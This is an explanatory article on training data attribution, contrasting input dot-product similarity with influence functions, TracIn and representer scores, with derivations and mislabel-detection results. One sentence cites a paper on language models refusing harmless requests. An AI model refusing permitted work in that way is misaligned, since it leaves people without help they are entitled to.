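# Why the dot product between training and test inputs does not measure training influence

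## Training influence, similarity and the model used to compare them

In machine learning, training data attribution means tracing a trained model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input, such as an image or a patient's record, with a label, such as the digit in the image or whether the patient returned to hospital. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions fit the labels. The trained model then makes predictions on test inputs, which are not in the training set.

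Someone who doubts a model's prediction may ask which training examples are responsible for it. A quick way to answer is to list the training examples that look most like the test input. Similarity is usually scored with the dot product x · x_test, which multiplies the two inputs coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. This takes almost no compute. A slower way is to list the examples whose removal from the training set would have changed the prediction, which may not be the same ones.

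Current work defines attribution as estimating how a model's output would change if one removed or reweighted a training example (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, 2026). Methods that score examples by similarity are also called attribution methods. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, contrast gradient-based methods, which estimate the effect of including an example, with representation-based methods, which assume that an example is influential if it lies close to the test prediction in some feature space. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, find influence and similarity so easy to confuse that they define separate terms: "data-influence" for the change that removing an example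 would cause, and "data-similarity" for scores computed from the data alone, without the model's outputs.

The input dot product is a similarity score computed from the inputs alone, without the labels or the model. Flipping half the training labels and retraining may change the model completely, but every dot product stays the same. This matters little for a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts by a vote among the k training examples closest to the test input, so removing a distant example does not change the prediction. Most other models fit one set of parameters to the whole training set, so any example can affect any prediction.

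### Leave-one-out retraining

Let the training set contain n examples z₁, …, zₙ, each a pair zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ) of input and label. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on example z. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ).

Leave-one-out retraining deletes a single example z, minimises the loss again on the remaining n − 1, and compares the two fitted models on the test example:

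L(z_test, θ̂₋z) − L(z_test, θ̂),

where θ̂₋z stands for the parameters fitted without z. If the difference is positive, the model does worse on the test example without z, and z was helpful. If it is negative, z was harmful. The label in z_test is up to the person asking. As Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, note, it need not be the true one. To find out what supported the model's prediction one uses the predicted label, and to find out what caused a mistake one uses the correct label.

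Retraining a model without one example directly tests that example's influence, but scoring a whole training set of n examples this way takes n + 1 rounds of training. Many models also start from random parameters and take their data in random order, so two runs on identical data differ a little. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that separating the effect of one deletion from that noise requires training at least on the order of 1/σ² models for an estimate with standard deviation σ.

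The leave-one-out test is also narrower than the everyday meaning of "responsible". If the training set holds two identical copies of an example, deleting one may barely change the prediction, even if deleting both would change it greatly. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that removing a group of related examples often changes a prediction by more than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Leave-one-out influence describes one example with all the others still present, so it can change when the others change, while the dot product between two inputs stays the same.

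### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoid the retraining by asking about a much smaller change. Deleting z lowers its weight in the average from 1/n to 0. Suppose instead that the weight changes by a tiny amount ε, so that training now minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and write θ̂(ε) for the result. At a minimum the gradient, the vector of first derivatives with respect to the parameters, is zero:

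∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

This holds for every small ε, so one can differentiate both sides with respect to ε and then set ε to 0. The first term gives H · dθ̂/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss R at θ̂. The second gives ∇L(z), the gradient of the loss on z at the fitted parameters, plus a piece that still carries the factor ε and vanishes. Hence

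dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

This is how the parameters respond to a little extra weight on z. The chain rule turns it into a response of the test loss:

influence of z on z_test = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

That expression is the influence function. Removing z means setting ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in test loss is +(1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z). Computing this doesn't require retraining the model. For a given test example, one can compute H⁻¹∇L(z_test) once and then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example.

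The idea of training influence comes from statistics. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured a data point's influence by how far deleting it moves the fitted coefficients. Jaeckel (1972) introduced the same linear approximation in the data weights as the "infinitesimal jackknife", and *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to machine learning.

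The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the average loss, because otherwise the gradient is not zero and the first equation fails. It also assumes that the average loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction, because otherwise H may not exist or may have no inverse. Deep networks usually violate at least one of these assumptions.

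Even where both hold, the formula gives only a linear approximation to the effect of removing a training example. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ, chosen to minimise the average of ½(x − θ)² over the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The best value is the mean, θ̂ = 4. Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2.5, a fall of 1.5. To estimate this fall with the influence function, note that the gradient at x = 10 is θ̂ − x = −6 and the second derivative is 1, so dθ̂/dε = 6. Removing the 10 corresponds to ε = −1/5, which gives a predicted fall of 1.2, a fifth too small. With n numbers, the estimate is too small by a fraction 1/n, which is negligible for a thousand numbers.

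In linear regression, the influence function's estimate can be corrected exactly. Cook used an identity that computes the coefficients without a given data point from the full fit, which avoids running n + 1 separate regressions. The exact change is the influence function's estimate multiplied by 1/(1 − v), where v measures how far the point's input lies from the bulk of the others. For the five numbers, v is 1/5, so the estimate of 1.2 becomes 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. How much a point moves the fit therefore depends on both how poorly the model fits it and how unusual its input is. In a dataset on American employment from 1947 to 1962, 1956 had the largest residual relative to its standard error, but deleting 1951 moved the coefficients most, although 1951 did not have the most unusual input either.

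For more general models, Giordano and colleagues prove a bound. If smoothness conditions hold, the Hessian is invertible, and individual gradients and second derivatives stay bounded, then the approximation's error in the parameters after deleting a fixed number of examples shrinks like 1/n². The effect of a single deletion typically shrinks only like 1/n, so the error becomes smaller relative to the effect as n grows. Koh and Liang also tested the formula experimentally. They fitted a logistic regression to 55,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, chose a test image that the model got wrong, and took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it in either direction. They then deleted each in turn and retrained the model. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely, which is good reason to treat the influence function as a stand-in for leave-one-out retraining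 in models of this type, at least for the most influential examples.

Upweighting a training example z and removing it change the test loss in opposite directions, so the sign of its influence depends on which is measured. A positive value of the influence function means that more weight on z raises the test loss, so harmful examples have positive values and helpful ones have negative values. Much of the literature uses the opposite sign. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) adds an extra minus sign to the definition so that positive means helpful, and Hammoudeh and Lowd also count positive influence as an improvement.

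A medical example from Koh and Liang shows influence of both signs. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The data originally included 24 children under ten, three of whom were readmitted. They removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, which left three readmissions among four children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, chosen at random, the influence function identified the four remaining training children as the most influential, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. The three readmitted children were strongly harmful, and the fourth was strongly helpful. All four shared with the test patient the feature that caused the misclassification, and only their labels explain why their influences had opposite signs.

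### Logistic regression

Koh and Liang compared influence with the input dot product using two-class logistic regression. This model suits the comparison because its loss is smooth and convex, so the influence function is well justified, and because its parameters act directly on the raw input, with no hidden layers. If the similarity of raw inputs tracked influence in any model that learns a fixed set of parameters, one would expect it to do so in this one.

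The model has one parameter for each coordinate of the input. It computes the weighted sum θᵀx and passes it through the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With labels y = +1 and y = −1, the probability of label y is

p(y | x) = σ(yθᵀx).

The quantity yθᵀx is the margin. It is positive when the model favours the correct label, and it grows with the model's confidence. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label:

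L(z, θ) = log(1 + exp(−yθᵀx)).

An example with a margin of 3 has a loss of about 0.05, and one with a margin of −3 has a loss of about 3.05. Differentiating once gives the gradient:

∇L(z, θ) = −σ(−yθᵀx) y x.

So the gradient of an example always lies along its own input x. The label decides which way it points along that line, and the factor σ(−yθᵀx) scales its length. That factor is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and about 0.95 at a margin of −3. Differentiating again and averaging over the training set gives the Hessian:

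H = (1/n) Σᵢ σ(θᵀxᵢ) σ(−θᵀxᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Here xᵢxᵢᵀ is the matrix of products of every pair of coordinates of xᵢ, and its weight is the product of the two class probabilities. The weight is largest, at ¼, when the two classes are equally probable, and falls towards 0 as the probability of either class approaches 1. H therefore reflects how far the training inputs extend in each direction, with the most weight on examples whose predicted class is least certain. The labels affect H only through the fitted θ.

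Even in this model, the loss is not always strictly convex and may have no minimum. If some corner pixel is blank in every training image, its parameter has no effect on the loss, and H has no inverse. If a straight boundary separates the two classes perfectly, the loss keeps falling as θ grows, so it has no minimum. The standard remedy for both problems is regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. A penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² adds λ to each diagonal entry of H, which makes it invertible. Koh and Liang include any such penalty in L, but the gradient and Hessian above are for the logistic loss alone.

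Statisticians had studied influence in logistic regression long before. In *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, Pregibon (1981) warned that a maximum-likelihood fit is extremely sensitive to outlying responses and extreme inputs, and built measures of their effect from quantities the fitting procedure already computes.

### Nearest neighbours and dot products

People who look for similar training examples often use distance instead of the dot product, taking the nearest neighbours of x_test in ordinary Euclidean space. The two are closely related, as one can see by expanding the squared distance:

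‖x − x_test‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖x_test‖² − 2 x · x_test.

The test input is the same for every candidate, so the ‖x_test‖² term in the squared distance does not affect the ranking. If all training inputs also have the same norm ‖x‖, only the dot product term varies, and the closest training input has the largest dot product. Ranking by distance and ranking by dot product then give the same order, so any argument about one applies to the other.

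When training inputs have unequal norms, the dot product and distance can rank their similarity to a test input very differently. Let x_test be (1, 1), and compare the training inputs (1, 1) and (3, 3). The first is identical to the test input, at distance 0, and has a dot product of 2. The second is at a distance of about 2.8 and has a dot product of 6. Raw images of digits have unequal norms because thick pen strokes fill more pixels than thin ones, so a dot product on raw pixels favours heavily inked images.

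For the comparison, Koh and Liang trained the logistic regression to distinguish 1s from 7s in MNIST and picked an arbitrary test image, a 7. Each training image has both a dot product with that 7 and an influence on it. Substituting the logistic gradient and Hessian into the influence function shows how the two scores differ. The influence formula also contains the inputs x and x_test, but it places H⁻¹ between them and multiplies the result by both labels and both wrong-label probabilities.

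## The influence formula for logistic regression, factor by factor

When one substitutes the logistic gradient −σ(−yθᵀx) y x, and its counterpart for the test example, into the influence function −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), the labels and σ factors move to the front, the two minus signs from the gradients cancel, and only the inputs stay on either side of H⁻¹:

influence of z on z_test = −y_test y · σ(−y_test θᵀx_test) · σ(−yθᵀx) · x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x.

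Koh and Liang highlight two terms in this expression that x · x_test lacks, the training-loss factor σ(−yθᵀx) and the matrix H⁻¹. The dot product also omits the two labels and the test-loss factor σ(−y_test θᵀx_test). Omitting the labels affects how training examples rank for a single test point, but omitting the test-loss factor does not, because it is the same positive number for every training example.

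### What each factor contributes

The product y_test y is +1 when the two labels agree and −1 when they differ. Both σ factors are always positive, so the sign of the influence depends only on whether the labels agree and on the sign of x_testᵀH⁻¹x. If x_testᵀH⁻¹x is positive, a training example with the same label as the test example is helpful and one with the other label is harmful. If it is negative, the reverse is true, so a training example can harm the prediction for a test example with the same label.

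The test-loss factor, the wrong-label probability of the test example, is the same for every training example, so it scales all the influences without changing their order. If two test examples with margins of −3 and 3 had the same input products, every influence on the badly predicted one would be about twenty times as large. If someone adds up influences over several test examples, the badly predicted ones therefore dominate the sum.

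Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, that if one measure of a model's behaviour on a test example is a strictly increasing function of another, the two rank training examples identically by exact influence. In two-class logistic regression, the test loss depends only on the test margin and falls as the margin rises. Ranking training examples by how much they raise the margin therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how much they lower the loss. The gradient of the margin is y_test x_test, with no σ factor.

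With more than two classes, ranking training examples by their effect on the test loss can give a different order from ranking them by their effect on a logit, the model's raw score for a class. Li and colleagues compared the two rankings for a logistic regression fitted to FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, measuring the effect of a single training step on each example. The rankings had a Kendall's τ of only 0.41, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones.

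The training-loss factor σ(−yθᵀx) has the same form as the test-loss factor, but it varies across training examples, so it affects their ranking by influence. An example that the model already fits with near certainty has almost no influence, however similar its input is to the test input.

The remaining factor, x_testᵀH⁻¹x, is a dot product corrected for the shape of the training loss. Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of z. Removing z moves the parameters further in directions that increase the loss on the other examples only slightly. The other examples enter the formula only through H⁻¹ and their effect on the fitted θ.

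### From the input dot product to influence

Restoring the missing factors one at a time produces a series of scores, each of which uses more information than the one before. A small example shows the differences. Suppose a fitted model has θ = (2, −1) and a diagonal Hessian with entries 0.5 and 0.25. The test input is (1, 1) with label +1, which gives a margin of 1 and a test-loss factor of 0.27. Compare three of the training examples:

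- A has input (2, 1) and label +1, so its margin is 3.
- B has input (1, 2) and label +1, so its margin is 0.
- C has input (2, 1) and label −1, so its margin is −3.

The table reverses the sign of the influence function so that positive scores mean "helpful" in the last three rows.

| Score | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input dot product | x_test · x | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Label-signed dot product | y_test y (x_test · x) | 3 | 3 | −3 |
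| Gradient dot product | y_test y σ(−y_test θᵀx_test) σ(−yθᵀx) (x_test · x) | 0.04 | 0.40 | −0.77 |
| Influence | y_test y σ(−y_test θᵀx_test) σ(−yθᵀx) (x_testᵀH⁻¹x) | 0.10 | 1.34 | −2.05 |

The input dot product is 3 for all three examples, so it does not distinguish them. Including the labels separates C from A and B without requiring a fitted model. The gradient dot product, which does require one, also separates A from B, because the model's prediction is confident for A and uncertain for B. Including the Hessian changes the product of inputs from 3 to 8 for A and C and to 10 for B, whose input lies further along the direction of lower curvature. The Hessian does not change the order of the examples here, but in general it can change both the order and the signs.

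The gradient dot product has a meaning of its own, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, use as the basis of a method called TracIn. Gradient descent with step size η on a single example z changes the parameters by −η∇L(z). To first order, the loss on the test example then falls by

η ∇L(z_test) · ∇L(z).

TracIn adds up these terms over all the steps that used z, or in practice over a few copies of the model saved during training. In a small neural network trained on MNIST, the first-order estimate of the change in test loss from a step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change, so the gradient dot product is a good estimate of what one small training step does.

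A training step on z moves the parameters once, whereas leave-one-out retraining removes z and minimises the loss again, so every other example helps determine the final parameters. In their FashionMNIST experiment, Li and colleagues compared the ranking from one training step with the ranking from the inverse Hessian, which approximates this retraining. The two rankings were almost unrelated over the whole list (τ = 0.043). They agreed better at the top, where the two top-5% lists shared 38% of their examples, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

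Pruthi and colleagues don't regard leave-one-out as the better standard, because it can miss the influence of duplicated examples. TracIn gives each copy credit for the steps that used it. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether one wants to know what training did or what training on a smaller dataset would have done.

The gradient dot product also splits up a finished prediction exactly, if the model is regularised. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖², the total gradient at the minimum is zero, which gives

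λθ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ σ(−yᵢθ̂ᵀxᵢ) yᵢ xᵢ.

The fitted parameters are a weighted sum of the training inputs. Taking the dot product of both sides with x_test and dividing by λ gives

θ̂ᵀx_test = (1/λn) Σᵢ σ(−yᵢθ̂ᵀxᵢ) yᵢ (xᵢ · x_test).

The left side is the model's log-odds for label +1 on the test input. Each term on the right is one training example's gradient dot product, apart from factors that all the terms share. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, prove the corresponding result for the last layer of a neural network, provided the last layer has this kind of penalty and training has reached a point where the gradient is zero.

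The sum accounts exactly for the current model's prediction, but an individual term is not the amount that the prediction would lose without that example. Removing an example changes θ̂, which changes the σ factor, and therefore the term, of every other example. Estimating the prediction after refitting requires the Hessian.

### More than two classes

With C classes, logistic regression has one parameter vector w_c for each class. It computes a logit w_c · x for each and turns the logits into probabilities p_1, …, p_C with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, derive the gradient dot product for this model. The gradient of the loss with respect to w_c is r_c x, where r is the residual: the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 in the position of the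 correct class and 0 elsewhere. Summing over the classes gives

∇L(z_test) · ∇L(z) = (r_test · r)(x_test · x).

The score is again a product of inputs times a number that depends on labels and fit. The residual r of a well-fitted example is close to zero in every entry, so it plays the role of the training-loss factor. With two classes, an example whose wrong label has probability q has a residual of (−q, q) or (q, −q), depending on its label. The dot product of the training and test residuals is then 2qq_test if the labels agree and −2qq_test if they differ. This matches the two-class formula except for the factor of 2, which appears because this version has two parameter vectors instead of a single θ.

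The residual also carries information that a label comparison loses. Hanawa and colleagues point out that its entry for the correct class is never positive and its other entries are never negative. If two examples share a label, every product in the sum r_test · r is therefore zero or positive, but if their labels differ, the sum can have either sign. Suppose a test example of class 1 has predicted probabilities (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) and a training example of class 2 has probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The residuals are (−0.8, 0.1, 0.7) and (0.1, −0.8, 0.7), and their dot product is 0.33. The model wrongly predicts class 3 for both. If their inputs are similar, a step on the training example also lowers the test example's score for class 3, which reduces the test example's loss even though the labels differ.

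The same factorisation applies to the output layer of a language model, which is in effect a logistic regression with one class for each token in the vocabulary. The network's last hidden state h takes the place of the input x. Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, average the hidden states and the residuals over up to 32 positions at the end of each text and start from the score

(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h_test)(rᵀ D r_test).

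Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, and D is a diagonal matrix that scales down the entries in which residuals are usually large. Together they only approximate the inverse Hessian, even within the output layer, because each training example contributes to the Hessian a product of one matrix for the classes and one for the inputs, and a sum of such products usually cannot be written as a single product. Min and colleagues found that a few extreme hidden-state products distorted the results, so they replaced the first bracket with a logarithmically compressed version, which moves their score further from the influence function.

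### What a dot product measures exactly

A plain dot product also gives the effect of a training step, although the step is a strange one. Li and colleagues consider a linear readout f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a fixed vector of features, such as the raw input or a network's activations. They give the training input x an auxiliary loss that ignores its label:

ℓ(w) = −f(x).

Lowering this loss means raising the output on x, whatever x is. The gradient with respect to w is −φ(x), so one gradient step of size η changes w to w + ηφ(x). The output on the test input was w · φ(x_test), and it becomes

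w · φ(x_test) + η φ(x) · φ(x_test).

The readout has risen by η times the dot product of the two feature vectors. This is exact because the readout is linear in w. The step size η is the same for every training example, so ranking the examples by dot product gives the same order as ranking them by this effect.

In logistic regression with φ(x) = x, the output is the log-odds of label +1. The input dot product therefore measures how much the log-odds of +1 on the test input would rise after an auxiliary step that raises the log-odds of +1 on the training input. The step that training would take on the example is ησ(−yθᵀx) y x. This step points in the opposite direction to the auxiliary step for examples labelled −1, and it is close to zero for well-fitted examples. In the table above, A and C have the same input, so the auxiliary step is the same for both, but a training step on C would lower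 the test log-odds.

Li and colleagues constructed this loss so that its effect would equal the similarity score, and nobody would train a classifier on it. The derivation is useful because it makes the assumptions behind the score explicit, but it does not make the score a measure of influence on a real prediction. Ranking by input dot product measures a change in output instead of a change in loss. It also treats all labels as the same and all examples as equally badly fitted, and it leaves out any refitting of the model afterwards.

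Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) derived a closely related measure in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*. They call two inputs similar to a network if a parameter change that alters the output on one also alters the output on the other. For a network with a single output f, the similarity score is ∇f(x) · ∇f(x_test), with gradients taken with respect to the parameters. In a linear model, ∇f(x) is x, so the score is the dot product of the inputs.

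Charpiat and colleagues also give a version in which every training input receives the same change in output instead of the same step size. For a linear model, this divides the dot product by ‖x‖². With the test input (1, 1), the score for the training input (1, 1) goes from 2 to 1, and the score for (3, 3) goes from 6 to 1/3. In a linear model, raising the output on (3, 3) raises the output on (1, 1) by a third as much. The plain dot product is larger for (3, 3) only because a longer input produces a larger step.

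Charpiat and colleagues left out the loss and the Hessian on purpose. They wanted to count how many training inputs a network treats as similar, and a score that includes the loss depends on the training criterion as well as on the network. A further problem with noisy labels is that the loss gradients remaining at the outputs by the end of training point in random directions. Ignoring the labels makes sense for counting similar inputs, but not for finding out which examples a prediction depends on.

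### Behaviour signal, parameter response and training signal

The logistic formula is a special case of a form that Li and colleagues derive for any model whose outputs are differentiable in its parameters. Let J_x be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on x with respect to the parameters. To first order, the effect of giving z more weight is

−s_testᵀ (J_test R J_xᵀ) s_train.

The training signal s_train is the derivative of the training loss with respect to the model's outputs on x. It gives the direction and strength of the example's push on its own prediction. The behaviour signal s_test is the derivative of the quantity to be explained, such as the test loss or a logit, with respect to the outputs on the test input. The parameter response R sits between the two signals in the formula and describes how the parameters change in response to the push. R is η times the identity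 matrix for a single gradient step and H⁻¹ for a refit to the new minimum.

In two-class logistic regression the output is θᵀx, so J_x is xᵀ. The training signal is −yσ(−yθᵀx), and for the test loss the behaviour signal is −y_test σ(−y_test θᵀx_test). With R = H⁻¹, multiplying these terms gives the factored formula from the start of this section. The label-agreement factor is the product of the signs of the two signals. Using input similarity alone amounts to treating both signals as constant and R as the identity.

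The one-step version comes from earlier work by Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland on how training on one example changes a network's prediction on another. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls its three parts similarity (K), normalisation (A) and prediction gap (G), and compares the effect of training to a force that originates in G. If the gap is zero, training on the example has no effect, however similar the inputs are. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on language models that refuse harmless requests, writes the change in the log-probabilities on the test input as approximately −ηAKG. In multiclass logistic regression, K is x · x_test times the identity matrix, G is the residual r, and the row of A for the correct test class is −r_test. Multiplying these gives a change of η(r_test · r)(x_test · x) in the log-probability of that class, which is the same product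 that Hanawa and colleagues give.

Li and colleagues tested how much the missing signals matter by adding them back to representation similarity, the dot product or cosine between a network's internal activations. They corrupted 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, trained an image classifier on it, and used each measure to search for the corrupted examples. They evaluated the searches by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Similarity alone got 0.218, barely above the roughly 0.2 expected from a random ranking. Adding the training signal raised this to 0.337, while the behaviour signal alone reached at most 0.224. The gradient dot product got 0.401 and an estimate of the influence function got 0.535, both with the loss on trusted examples as the behaviour. The training signal closed about two thirds of the gap between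 similarity and the gradient dot product, but little more than a third of the gap between similarity and the influence function. Finding corrupted labels is only an indirect test of influence, since it involves no leave-one-out retraining.

The behaviour signal mattered more in a second test, in which Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on science questions, a tenth of which had wrong answers inserted. Similarity alone scored 0.100 at finding these questions, no better than chance. Adding only the training signal lowered the score, but adding both signals raised it to 0.984.

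## What is lost when the training loss is left out

The input dot product leaves out the training-loss factor σ(−yθᵀx), so it overstates the influence of training examples that the model already fits well and understates the influence of those it fits badly, which are often outliers or mislabeled.

### Why well-fitted examples have little influence

At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all n examples add up to zero. If one example z has a gradient close to zero, the gradients of the other n − 1 must also add up to almost zero. The fitted parameters are then nearly optimal for the remaining examples too, so retraining without z barely changes them. This applies both to removing z completely and to the tiny change in its weight that defines the influence function.

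A support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which is flat at zero for every example with a margin above 1. Deleting such an example does not change the fitted model. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so every example keeps some influence, but at large margins each extra unit of margin divides the training-loss factor by about 2.7.

The argument fails if the remaining examples barely constrain some parameter. Suppose that only one email in a spam dataset contains a certain word, that the model has a parameter for this word, and that the penalty on large parameters is very small. Training can raise the parameter until the email has a margin of 5 and a gradient close to zero. Without the email, only the penalty acts on the parameter, so the parameter returns to zero. The training-loss factor measures how strongly an example still affects the gradient when training ends.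 Calculating how far the parameters would move if the example were removed also requires the Hessian.

### Two examples with the same dot product

Take the model from the earlier table, with θ = (2, −1) and the test input (1, 1) labelled +1, and compare two new training examples:

- D has input (3, 1) and label +1, so its margin is 5 and its training-loss factor is 0.0067.
- E has input (2, 2) and label −1, so its margin is −2 and its training-loss factor is 0.88.

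The inputs of D and E both have a dot product of 4 with the test input, so a ranking by dot product treats them equally. But in the gradients, E's input has about 130 times the weight of D's. With the Hessian from the same table and a training set of 1,000 examples, the influence function predicts that removing D would raise the test loss by about 0.00002, while removing E would lower it by about 0.0028. Both changes are small compared with the test loss of 0.31, but E's is about 160 times as large as D's.

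In an accurate model, most training examples are like D, including most of a test input's nearest neighbours. So when Koh and Liang removed only the training-loss factor from the influence formula for their 1s and 7s, many training images whose influence was close to zero received high scores.

Leaving out the training loss understates the influence of mislabelled examples. If someone relabels an image of a 7 as a 1, its dot products with test images do not change, but its training-loss factor rises from near 0 to near 1, unless the model fits the wrong label. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) gives an example from a model trained on MNIST with some labels flipped. For one misclassified digit, all ten of the most harmful training images had flipped labels, while the ten most helpful were all correctly labelled 9s. In a second example, only three of the ten most harmful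 images had flipped labels, and some of the others were scans with odd patterns or artefacts.

### Searching for wrong labels

Wrong labels are convenient for testing the training-loss factor, because an experimenter can insert them and then check which scores detect them. Koh and Liang ran an early version of this test with a logistic regression that classified emails as spam or not based on their words. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the 4,147 training emails, then simulated a person who checks emails in a given order and corrects any wrong labels.

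To order the emails, they used self-influence, the influence of an example on its own loss. Setting the test example equal to the training example in the logistic formula and reversing the sign gives

self-influence of z = σ(−yθᵀx)² · xᵀH⁻¹x.

Self-influence is never negative, because training on an example always helps the model fit that example. Over 40 repetitions with different flipped labels, checking emails in order of self-influence repaired the dataset faster than checking those with the highest training loss first or checking at random.

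The training loss increases with the training-loss factor σ(−yθᵀx), so sorting emails by either gives the same order. The advantage of self-influence over loss must therefore come from xᵀH⁻¹x. The input dot product of an email with itself is its squared norm, so a checker who ranked emails by it would start with those containing the most words.

Later experiments support using self-influence to find wrong labels, but they don't always favour the version with the Hessian. *f-INE* (2025) repeated the test with a small neural network on MNIST, with 20% of the labels wrong. Its method performed almost identically to TracIn, which does not use the Hessian, and had on average 3.83% better recall than influence functions.

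*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) tested self-influence and three other scores, all computed with TracIn, on three image datasets and three tabular ones. Self-influence detected mislabeled examples well when more than 10% of the labels were wrong and the errors were spread evenly over the classes. None of the four scores could detect anomalous inputs, such as clothing images added to a set of digits. This is probably because a network can easily learn whatever label a cluster of strange images carries, after which their loss is low. The training-loss factor is large for examples whose labels the model predicts poorly, and an unusual input need not be one of them.

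### Similarity weighted by training loss

The simplest repair to a similarity score is to multiply it by the missing factor. This is what representer point selection does, the method that Yeh and colleagues built on their decomposition of a network's prediction. For a training input with last-layer features f and a test input with features f_test, the score is

α (f · f_test),

where α is proportional to the training signal with its sign reversed, which is yσ(−yθᵀx) in two-class logistic regression. An example therefore needs both similar features and a poor fit to get a high score.

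Yeh and colleagues used the score to explain a mistake. A network trained on animal photographs misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, labeling 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the training images that counted most strongly against "antelope" included the same four pictures. Each of the four showed an antelope but was labeled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. Their features resembled those of the test images, and training on their labels led the network to suppress "antelope" for images with such features. A plain similarity score would not have distinguished these four from correctly labeled pictures of antelopes.

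In a second experiment, they flipped 40% of the labels in a two-class set of cars and horses, which cut the test accuracy of a logistic regression to 0.55. Checking examples in order of the size of α found as many wrong labels as checking them by influence, and retraining on the corrected data gave a higher test accuracy. With two classes, sorting by the size of α is the same as sorting by training loss, so this result differs from Koh and Liang's, in which self-influence beat training loss. The noise rate and the data differed, so the two experiments do not show which score is better in general, but in both, a score based on fit clearly beat random checking.

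### Wrong labels in a deep network

Li and colleagues compared methods for finding harmful training images in a larger model, including a similarity score that uses no information about fit. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of them wrongly labelled, and set aside 5,000 correctly labelled images as a trusted set. Each method ranked the training images by how much they appeared to harm the network's behaviour on the trusted images. The similarity score compared the network's final activations for a training image with the average activations for trusted images of a class.

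The main measure was again the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). At each point in a ranked list of images, precision is the share of images so far that have wrong labels, and recall is the share of all wrong labels found so far. The AUPRC averages precision over the range of recall. A random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of images in the data that have wrong labels.

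Representation similarity scored 0.216 and a random order 0.198. A similarity measure based on gradients of the network's output, which also ignores labels, scored 0.197. The methods that used gradients of the training loss scored between 0.345 and 0.602, depending on the method and on how it measured behaviour on the trusted images. The best result came from TracIn with the logit of the correct class as the behaviour. Of the 10% of images that it ranked as most harmful, 83% had wrong labels, compared with 22% for representation similarity.

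Li and colleagues then removed the top 10% of each list and retrained the network. Removing the images chosen by the best version of TracIn raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7 points, and removing those chosen by similarity lowered it by 2.7. This experiment tested group removal rather than leave-one-out influence, but it shows that the better lists contained images that lowered test accuracy.

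Similarity stayed close to chance when the share of wrong labels changed. It scored 0.062 with 5% wrong labels and 0.367 with 40%, where a random order scored 0.395. TracIn with the correct-class logit scored 0.329 at 5% and 0.800 at 40%.

The gap was less consistent across network architectures. On VGG-19, an older image classifier, similarity scored 0.369, more than the best gradient dot product (0.308) or the best estimate of the influence function (0.307). Only TracIn still scored much higher, at 0.801. The difference between architectures may be due to training length, which was 100 epochs (passes through the data) for VGG-19 and 40 for ResNet-18. A network that trains for longer has more chance to memorise wrong labels. Once it does, the mislabelled examples have low losses and small gradients at the final parameters. TracIn also uses copies of the network saved earlier in training,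 when those examples still had high losses.

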